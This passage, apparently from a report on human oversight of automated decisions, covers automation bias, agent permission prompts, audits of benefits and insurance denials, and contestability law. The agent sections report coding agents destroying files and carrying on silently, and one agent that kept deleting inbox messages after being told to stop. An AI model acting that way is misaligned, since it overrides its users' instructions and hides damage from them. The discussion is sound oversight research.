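In the earlier example, the system is right 90% of the time and the caseworker is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, she will disagree with 80% of the system's wrong answers. If someone else then reviews every disagreement and always gets it right, *d* is 80%, but that person has to review 26% of all cases. If the caseworker sees the system's answer first, she may simply adopt it, and then there is no disagreement to prompt a review.

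The evidence on these checks is encouraging but mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which forcing functions reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out unaided. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three kinds of forcing functions failed to reduce bias. They did especially little for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

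People who record a judgment first may also still abandon it. The pathologists described earlier made their own estimates first, yet sometimes gave up a correct estimate for the AI system's wrong one. This method would probably work better if an office kept the first judgment on file and sent disagreements with the AI system to a different person.

People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Managers who judge a tool by how much their staff like it may therefore remove the features that reduce overreliance.

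An office could instead require written reasons from everyone, not only from staff who disagree with the software. That would remove one incentive to agree, but there is little direct evidence that it would catch more errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists stating reasons among the forcing functions that researchers have used to reduce overreliance, but it doesn't separate the effect of stating reasons from the effects of the others. It also cites a finding that people relied less on AI when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

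What the caseworker has to write probably matters. If "high risk score" counts as a reason, she can paste it into every file, but if she must name a piece of evidence that the software didn't use, she has to open the file to find one.

### A second source before an arrest

The rule favours checking face matches under almost any plausible numbers. Suppose only half of the matches that police want to act on are wrong, and a wrongful arrest does £50,000 of irreversible harm. A check that catches 60% of the errors prevents an expected £15,000 of harm per match, enough to pay for many days of a detective's time. Most of these investigations can also wait a few days.

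The check has to use something other than the suspect's face. In the earlier example, two line-up identifications raised the chance that the suspect was guilty only from 9% to 15%. Suppose the police instead obtain phone records that place him near the crime, and that such records are 20 times as likely for the culprit as for an innocent man. They would raise the chance from 9% to 67%. If the records place him 400 miles away, the police can drop him as a suspect and keep looking.

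A corroboration rule forbids officers from seeking a warrant until they have evidence of this kind. This is stricter than Washington State's law, which, according to Green, requires "meaningful human review" of government decisions that involve facial recognition. A detective who has compared two photographs could claim to have done such a review, as the detective in Angela Lipps's case might have. Under a corroboration rule, a judge can ask to see the phone record or the receipt.

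The support for such rules comes from individual cases rather than trials of the rules. Records could have cleared Lipps and Jalil Richardson, for example. A corroboration rule would do less in a case like Robert Dillon's, where the officer allegedly knew of contrary evidence and left it out of his application. To prevent that, officers would also have to tell the judge that they had used a face search and disclose any evidence they had found in the suspect's favour.

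### When an agent asks for permission

Users of AI agents often have to approve an action before the agent takes it. The danger is *approval fatigue*, where people stop reading the requests because they see so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless.

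A test in which some of the commands were dangerous is more informative. According to a blog post about Anthropic's results by Hyrax, a software company, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the numbers used above, a check had to catch about 15% of errors to be worthwhile, so this one would be barely worthwhile at first and would soon fall below that threshold.

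An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify letting software review most actions by default, and it benefits commercially when its agents work longer without interruption. The gap is very large, but an independent test would make it more convincing.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

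These figures put *d* at about 60% and *f* at about 6%. With these values, the check in the benefits example prevents a loss of about £600 and costs about £390, so it is still worthwhile. But the participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the requests. A developer who sees a hundred harmless requests in a row has much less reason to stay alert.

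Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by setting rules in advance. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked about an overreach action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

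Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report approving actions this way than those who did not (70% versus 43%).

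The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. However, developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions, including destructive commands, without close review. The answers are self-reported and can't show that inspecting diffs made developers more careful, though having something concrete to look at may help.

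Several designers have therefore proposed more informative requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user could recover from an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking actions green, yellow or red by how easily the user can undo them, and having the agent pause if nobody answers. Both ideas are sensible, but a red label could also lose its effect if people saw it fifty times a day.

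### Making actions reversible

A request for permission works only if the user notices the mistake in time, but a backup reduces *L*, so it can limit the damage even when nobody was paying attention.

Many users have no such protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report disasters than minor mishaps, so permanent loss is probably less common among all the mistakes agents make. In most reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, so users can't count on an agent to tell them they need the backup.

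Zhong and colleagues built a file system that puts an agent's changes in a holding area and leaves the original files intact until the user accepts the new versions. It also takes snapshots so the agent can inspect the effects of a command and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it (99% of the time) and interrupted the user less.

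The system's own designers ran these tests. Somebody also still has to review the changes before accepting them, but the user can do that once, at the end, by looking at the actual results, instead of responding to permission requests for commands whose effects may not be obvious.

A file system can't undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password. A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while, for instance by holding the agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them. The user has to confirm the rest beforehand, and software outside the agent has to enforce the confirmation. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

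Confirmation should work better if the user rarely has to give it. One way to reduce requests is to use a *sandbox*, a closed-off area in which an agent can run commands without reaching anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox reduced requests by 84%. A developer who would have seen 100 requests in a session would then see 16, well below the 50 after which Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands. A larger share of those 16 would be risky, which might also help her stay alert. But even early in a session, the testers were catching only about 17% of dangerous commands.

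## How can wrong decisions be noticed when few people complain?

Even a good check before a decision misses some errors, and someone has to notice them later. Most agencies and companies leave much of this to appeals from the people they have wronged. But those people often can't tell that anything went wrong, so a faulty system can run for years with few complaints.

### Why errors stay hidden

Some people never learn that software influenced a decision about them. A claimant might question a refusal based on a data match, but if she thinks an official read her whole file, she may assume he had a good reason to refuse her. Others suspect a mistake but are too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal. In Michigan, tens of thousands of people never appealed the fraud penalties they received under MiDAS.

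Some errors stay hidden because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a bank uses software to score 1,000 loan applicants and rejects 300, of whom 210 would have repaid. The bank sees every default among the 700 people it accepted, but it can't see that rejecting those 210 was a mistake, and they can't prove it. If the bank responds only to the mistakes it can see, it will tighten its rules and reject even more people who would have repaid.

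A bank could check its rejections by lending to a few rejected applicants at random. If it lends to 30 of them and 21 repay, it can estimate that about 70% of the people it rejects would repay, give or take 16 percentage points. It would lose money on the other nine loans. Some institutions can't run such a test. A child protection agency, for instance, can't send children back at random to homes its software rates as dangerous.

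### Counting appeals and counting errors

Errors in benefits decisions are relatively easy to find, because the right answer usually depends on facts that someone can look up, but counting successful appeals can miss most of them. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 5,000 are wrong. If 10% of the people it wrongs appeal and 80% of those win, the agency reverses 400 decisions. If nobody else wins an appeal, the reversals suggest an error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 5%.

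Very different systems could produce the same 400 reversals.

| Wrong decisions | Share of wronged people who appeal | Reversals, if 80% win | Errors expected in a random audit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 400 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 400 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 400 | 200 |

In a random audit, the agency picks cases at random from all its decisions, including those nobody challenged, and has someone decide each one again from the original evidence. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, an audit of 1,000 cases would estimate the error rate at about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000)). At the £100 per review assumed earlier, the audit would cost £100,000, whereas deciding every case again would cost £10 million.

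The auditors should reach their own decision before they see the system's, or they may defer to it too. They will also make mistakes. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and the auditors catch every error but wrongly disagree with 2% of the correct decisions, the audit will show an error rate of 6.9%. The agency should therefore have someone else settle the disagreements.

Random audits are poor at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 1,000 leads to a wrongful eviction, a random sample of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none of these cases. The agency can partly solve this by auditing extra cases from groups more likely to suffer such errors, such as people with several part-time jobs. An audit also identifies only the wronged people in its sample. To help the other 4,950 or so in the example, the agency would have to work out what caused the 50 errors it found and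 search its records for the same causes.

### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, require doctors to get approval before providing many treatments. Insurers use both staff and software to decide these requests, so the figures below are not error rates for AI.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

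People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the success rate of appeals can't be applied to all refusals. People appealed 11.5% of refusals and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, which means that 9.3% of all refusals were successfully appealed. The share of refusals that were wrong would be about 9% if every unappealed refusal was right, and about 98% if every one was wrong. Even 9% may be too high, because KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked required documents, and an insurer can be right to refuse an incomplete request.

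The overturn rate also depends on the rules for appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, for decisions from 2025, large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed, compared with 47% for insurers that run Medicaid plans. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may make the insurer more careful. The 67% doesn't show an improvement on the previous year's 80.7%, because it covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0% may have had no appeals.

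A random audit gives a better idea of the error rate than complaints do. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an audit by the health department's inspector general, who randomly sampled 250 refusals issued by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases, the insurer had asked for more documents even though the file already contained enough evidence. In others, it had applied its own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Insurers could dispute some of these findings, because Medicare's guidance was unclear about whether they could use such criteria.

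The audit found that 13% of denials were wrong, far below the roughly 75% of appealed denials that insurers overturned in 2014–2016. But counting only successful appeals would have understated the problem. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or 5.7%. If 13% of that year's denials were wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 195,000 requests, more than twice as many as they overturned. This comparison is rough because the audit covered a single week in 2019.

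The inspector general published the audit's results almost three years after the refusals, too late for the patients involved. Frequent small audits would reduce the time it takes to notice an error (*D* in the earlier formula).

### Errors in 8,000 of 8,100 survivor claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) makes monthly payments to the families of veterans who died because of their military service. Since 2020, it has used software that extracts data from death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets the rules, the software can grant it and notify the family without human involvement. Otherwise, it passes the claim to staff, so it never refuses a claim itself.

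The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of the roughly 8,100 claims that the software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. It estimated that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters broke a legal or procedural requirement.

| Type of error | Estimated number of decisions |
|---|---|
| Did not properly list the evidence | At least 8,000 |
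| Explained the decision too briefly for the rules at the time | At least 7,900 |
| Omitted findings in the family's favour from the letter | At least 7,000 |
| Listed information in the wrong order on an internal form | About 6,500 |
| Led to an improper payment | At least 190 |

WHQR's headline *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) is misleading, because the evidence supported most of the grants. Some of the paperwork errors could still matter, because findings in a family's favour normally bind officials who review the claim later, and a widow who doesn't know about those findings may not be able to rely on them in a dispute.

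The improper payments came to at least US$2.7 million. WHQR describes one case in which the software attributed a veteran's death to high blood pressure, for which he had a recognised disability, but his death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. His family received more than US$22,000.

Appeals would have revealed few of these errors, because people who receive money have little reason to complain. Even those who receive too little may not realise it. In a separate review, VA OIG examined 150 automated claims for burial benefits and estimated that 16% of such claims were underpaid, by a total of about US$1.9 million.

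The VA could have noticed some of the problems with survivor claims much earlier. In April 2020, an analyst reported that the software's decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Officials closed the report that month without changing anything. The VA reviewed the quality of the software's decisions, but its checklist focused on whether the software had followed its rules and reached the right result. Reviewers didn't check whether the letters included everything the law required, so they could have reviewed every case and still missed the most common errors. The VA OIG lists its recommendation to revise the checklist as completed in July 2026.

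### Is an automated tool causing evidence errors?

Another VA tool, Automated Decision Support, helps staff decide disability claims. It collects a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and data, and writes a summary for the official who decides the claim. It can also order a medical examination if it finds too little evidence.

The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, investigated the tool in a report published by KSL. The VA introduced the tool in December 2021. The VA's count of errors in gathering evidence for claims rose from about 66,000 in the 2021 financial year to more than 329,000 in 2026. Among decisions that veterans asked a senior official to review, the share sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important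 details.

The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It attributes the increase to a fourfold rise in requests for review between 2020 and 2026. It normally counts these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision, so more challenges would reveal more errors. That rise alone would have raised the count from 66,000 to about 264,000, so the VA's explanation could account for most of the increase. But it doesn't explain why officials sent back a larger *share* of the decisions they reviewed. The tool may be responsible, but veterans may also have chosen stronger cases to challenge, or the claims may have become harder to decide.

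The VA also cites an accuracy rate of close to 94% in a sample that includes both approvals and denials. This is better evidence than a count of appeals, but it measures accuracy per medical condition, not per claim. If a veteran claims for five conditions and errors are independent, a 94% accuracy rate leaves a 27% chance of at least one error. The quality of the VA's own checks is also in doubt, since VA OIG (2024) told Congress that it was still finding deficiencies in them. Even a reliable overall rate wouldn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't separate claims that used the tool from those that didn't.

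To settle this question, the VA would need to record which claims used the tool and audit a random sample of claims decided with and without it, including claims nobody challenged. The auditors should compare claims for the same conditions from the same months, since the VA uses the tool only for certain conditions. If the VA introduced the tool in different offices at different times, they could also check whether errors rose in each office when it arrived. The most convincing test would be to withhold the summary from a random selection of claims. The VA plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027, and a fair comparison will be harder once few claims are decided without it.

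For each error, the auditors should also note whether the missing evidence was in the veteran's file and whether the official opened the file. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a review of automated summaries for high blood pressure claims, states that staff must still search for relevant evidence themselves. If an official relied on a summary that left out a record in the file, both the tool and uncritical deference contributed to the error. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the treatment records of a veteran whose asthma claim the VA had refused without examining him. This one case shows that a summary can be wrong, but not how often that happens.

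### Overrides, complaints and tip-offs

Staff who use a system every day may notice its mistakes long before anyone appeals. Studying their overrides, the cases in which they set aside the software's output, is one way to learn what they know. The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined a rule-based program that Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) staff use to decide disability claims. The program warns them about possible mistakes and calculates some results. Staff overrode it about 50,800 times in six months of 2024.

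The inspector general estimated that about 5,200 of these overrides were unwarranted, and that staff gave poor reasons for another 4,700 that were warranted. About nine in ten overrides were warranted, so staff had found tens of thousands of cases that the program's warnings or results didn't fit. But the VBA had removed override reviews from its quality teams' duties in 2020, and so lost a chance to correct staff mistakes and to use the warranted overrides to improve the program.

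A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that staff have stopped checking it. An office could find out which by giving staff invented files with known errors and counting how many errors they catch.

Complaints are more useful when an office groups them by cause. Suppose 300 of the agency's 400 successful appeals involved wages that belonged to someone else with the same name. If a different official handles each appeal, all 300 may look like isolated mistakes. Once someone groups them, the agency can search its records for everyone whose wages it matched by name alone, including people who never complained. This works best for systems with fixed rules.

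A single tip can also reveal a fault. Dayton Daily News' *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* reports that the inspector general received an allegation about a disability payment calculator in November 2023. Investigators tried the scenarios in the allegation and confirmed the calculator gave wrong results. They didn't need to wait for veterans to appeal. But because the scenarios were invented, the test couldn't show how many real people had lost money. VA OIG's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) recommended correcting the faulty scenarios and testing the calculator further.

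Whistleblowers can explain how a system fails, and journalists can make it harder for an agency to ignore them. They usually can't tell how common the failure is, because they tend to hear about the cases that went wrong. Their reports are a good reason to run an audit, which is still needed to measure the failure rate.

### Public registers and incident databases

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The Dutch city that de Troya and colleagues studied lists 18 systems in use, including the welfare tool Avola, and the entry for Avola describes its data, its legal basis and how to complain. Registers help lawyers and campaigners ask questions, and compiling one can make officials think about risks they had overlooked. But a claimant can't learn from an entry whether the tool made a mistake in her case. Participants in the study's workshops also identified dangers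 that weren't apparent from the register alone, such as a gradual decline in the system's performance.

Incident databases collect failures from many organisations, so they can reveal problems that recur in different places. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label the 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and all three classed 147 of them, or 11%, as overreliance. The share among all AI failures could be quite different, because people are much more likely to report a chatbot's invented court cases than a benefits claim that someone quietly gave up.

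The labels are also unreliable. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. The published results imply that the models and the researcher each labelled 37 incidents as overreliance, but only 26 of these were the same. If the same pattern held for the whole database, about 44 of the 147 incidents labelled as overreliance would be false positives, and the models would have missed about 200 others. The true count would then be around 310, more than twice the published one. This estimate is itself uncertain, because the researchers also say that the models had labelled half of the 100 incidents as overreliance, which would be 50 rather than 37. They consider the labels good enough to describe broad trends but not to support stronger claims.

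## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

To *contest* a decision is to challenge it as wrong, with evidence, before someone who can overturn it. An audit may show that a bank wrongly refuses one loan applicant in 20, but each of those applicants still has to contest her own refusal to get the loan.

Suppose a woman is offered a job that starts in six weeks, in a town she can't reach by bus, and asks her bank to lend her €12,000 for a car. The bank's software estimates that she has a 74% chance of repaying, and the bank lends only above 80%. A clerk confirms the refusal in a few seconds. But the software has counted an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name, and without that debt the estimate would have been 88%.

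### Five links in a chain

To get the refusal overturned in time, she needs five things.

| What she needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| To know that software helped decide, and how | She assumes a banker read her whole application |
| Reasons she can check | The letter mentions only an "insufficient score" |
| Access to the evidence | The bank won't show her the file with the other woman's debt |
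| A reviewer with power and time | The complaints clerk sees the mistake but can't change the score |
| A decision that waits for her appeal, or a very quick appeal | She wins in week nine, after the employer has hired someone else |

A person needs all five of these to contest a decision. Many people with Robodebt debts, for example, had the right to go to a tribunal but did not have the reasons for their debts, which they needed to make a case. If each of the five is present 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five are present in only 33% of cases. Guaranteeing one of them raises this to 41%.

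The last link is easiest to provide when a decision would take away something the person already has. A rule with *suspensive effect* keeps a decision from taking effect while an appeal is pending, so a benefits claimant keeps her payments until her appeal is heard. But the rule can't give people something they don't yet have, as with the refused hip therapy, so the woman who needs a car depends on a quick appeal.

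### Contestation and recourse

The bank's letter might add that the bank would have lent her €7,000. She could accept the smaller loan and buy an older car. This is *recourse*, changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision while assuming that the first was valid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have studied recourse in depth but neglected contestation, in which a person assumes that the decision was invalid.

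Recourse would help her if she were a risky borrower. Here, she would have to adapt to the bank's mistake, and the other woman's debt would still be in her file the next time she applied.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions that people easily confuse. The first is the decision the bank would make if it knew whether the applicant would repay. The second is the decision that her true data justify, given how much risk the bank accepts, which here means lending if people with her data have more than an 80% chance of repaying. The third is the decision the bank actually makes, using its model's estimate and the data it has on file. The third can differ from the second because the file or the model is wrong, and the second can differ from the first because the data leave something out.

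### Why an explanation may not help

Many tools for explaining AI decisions show how the output would change if the input changed. One might show a woman who was refused a loan that she would have got it with €150 more income a month. She may object that two people who differ by €150 should get the same answer. Even if she is right, the bank may have been correct to refuse her and wrong to approve the slightly richer applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the conflict between her principle and the bank's decisions shows only that the bank decides wrongly somewhere near her case.

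Another common method, LIME, estimates whether each fact raises or lowers the model's prediction for people similar to her. It might suggest that asking for a *larger* loan would raise her chances, which seems absurd. This is even weaker evidence, because the model's estimates could be somewhat wrong without changing anybody's decision. Her intuition could also be mistaken. A bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and an exceptionally high income may go with irregular self-employment and a higher risk of default.

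An explanation helps a person contest a decision when it identifies evidence they can check. For example, if a bank tells a customer that it counted an unpaid debt from 2023, she knows what to dispute.

### Three grounds for a successful challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards.

Incorrect data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision. The woman proves that the debt isn't hers, the bank runs the model again, and the estimate rises to 88%. The bank can hardly reject this result without doubting the model it relies on. To use this ground, she needs to see the data and test the model with corrected values.

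Another ground for contesting a decision is that equally good models disagree about it, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the bank builds 100 models in the same way, varying only details such as the random numbers used in training, and all predict equally well overall. If 60 refuse her and 40 approve her, at least 40 must be wrong about what her data justify. Freiesleben and colleagues think this gives her grounds to contest the refusal unless the bank has good reason to prefer the model it chose. The disagreement seems a better reason to have a person review her case than to give her the loan, since most of the models still refuse her. Agreement wouldn't prove much either if all the models used the same false debt.

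She can also offer *overruling evidence*, facts the software did not use, such as the signed contract for her new job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the bank's model may have no way to score a job contract, so she has to persuade a person that it is strong enough evidence to change the decision. A student flagged by cheating-detection software is in a similar position when she presents her drafts and handwritten notes.

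Providing all this would cost the bank money, because it would have to train extra models, read what applicants send in, and perhaps reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision maker can't support a challenge, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. The three grounds don't cost the same to support, however. Showing the woman her own data is cheap, and in her case it would be enough to let her contest the decision.

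Freiesleben and colleagues' account works best when both sides want the right answer. A bank loses money by turning away a good borrower, but the companies that review Medicare requests earn money from refusals. The account leaves open who should provide the evidence and mediate in such cases. It also sets aside objections to the rule itself, although a Dutch parent with accurate data in her file could still have faced a ruinous demand under the all-or-nothing approach.

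### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City ended people's welfare payments. Recipients could object in writing beforehand, but they got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process required a hearing before payments stopped.

The judgment covers nearly everything a person needs to contest a decision. The recipient must receive notice and reasons, and she can appear in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must decide on the basis of the law and the evidence from the hearing, and must state the reasons. The Court was concerned that someone wrongly cut off could lose the means to live while she waited. It accepted that the government would pay some people who weren't entitled to the money and would probably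 never get it back.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require the same kind of hearing before the government stopped disability benefits, partly because eligibility for them didn't depend on financial need. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. These resemble the quantities in the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile. Whether people get such a hearing before their benefits stop therefore depends on a court's guess about how well they can manage without the money, and some disabled people have nothing else to live on.

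Due process limits the government, not private companies, so a US bank can refuse a loan without a hearing. Other federal laws require lenders to give their main reasons for a refusal and credit agencies to investigate entries that people dispute. Those laws could help the woman find the false debt, but she could still be without the car while the agency investigates.

### Automated decisions under EU law

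The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers private companies. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

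The bank might argue that Article 22 does not cover the refusal because a clerk was involved. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder to argue in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to assess borrowers. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret this to mean that the court considers the whole process and not only who was formally responsible. On that reading, a decision could count as automated even if an official had real power to depart from the score. But they warn that an outsider can almost never prove whether a person actually made the decision.

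Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people much of the evidence they need. The right to express a point of view could cover new evidence, and the duty to correct inaccurate data could require the bank to show applicants what it holds. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in a case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. This would help the woman contest the refusal if she can choose which data to change, but if the bank chooses, she may get only advice on recourse.

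### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed many of these duties.

| Article | Duty | Start date for uses such as credit and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 |
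| 26 | Organisations that use the systems must assign competent overseers with authority and support, and tell people when a system helps decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Those organisations must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028.

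Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is closest to what the woman needs. She could ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if she thought the refusal harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that nobody can use the right until then.

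If a high-risk system is already in use when the Act's main rules begin, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits office could have almost four more years to run an old system without meeting these duties.

Some transparency duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). This duty doesn't help the woman, because she never talked to the system that scored her.

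The Act may also exclude simple software. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably isn't an "AI system" under the Act's definition, and Robodebt's arithmetic probably wouldn't be either. The GDPR can still apply to both kinds of software, since Article 22 doesn't depend on how sophisticated they are.

The Act also doesn't guarantee reviewers enough time. Article 26 requires them to have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't cover workload. Article 14 makes providers responsible for helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but the organisation using the system decides how many files each reviewer handles. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles together should oblige that organisation to address the causes of automation bias that it controls. Courts may not agree, since Article 26 doesn't refer to automation bias.

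### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept the GDPR's restrictions after leaving the EU, then loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most significant decisions entirely by software if they tell people about each decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

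These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Being able to contest a decision matters more after the change, because the law now does less to prevent automated decisions. If a lender's letters are vague or its reviewers can't change a decision, an applicant loses much of the protection that replaced the old restriction.

### When a court presumes the computer is right

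From 1999, the UK's Post Office used Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu that was not AI, in its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of many sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran local branches, and more than 900 were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. Faults in Horizon had caused many of the apparent shortfalls.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 law required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before relying on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered that requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999, just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon.

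The presumption doesn't prevent a defendant from challenging the computer, but she has to find some evidence of a fault first. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about the system but didn't get what she needed. In 2010 a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew.

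Misra had most of the other things a person needs to contest a decision. She knew the accusation, she had a lawyer, the court had the power to acquit her, and she was not punished before the verdict. She still could not contest the accusation effectively because she lacked the evidence.

The presumption let prosecutors rely on Horizon's figures without first showing that they were sound, while defendants had to show a fault in a system they couldn't inspect. The Post Office's failure to disclose the faults also contributed, because disclosure would have given defendants the evidence to rebut the presumption. If the Post Office was determined to hide the faults, it might have misled courts under the old rule too.

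In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed that April. Restoring the 1984 rule could slow ordinary trials, since so many now involve phones and other digital devices. Some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that anyone relying on a computer's records should disclose its known faults, error logs and audits. This would more directly address the problem Misra faced, without requiring prosecutors to prove that every device is perfect.

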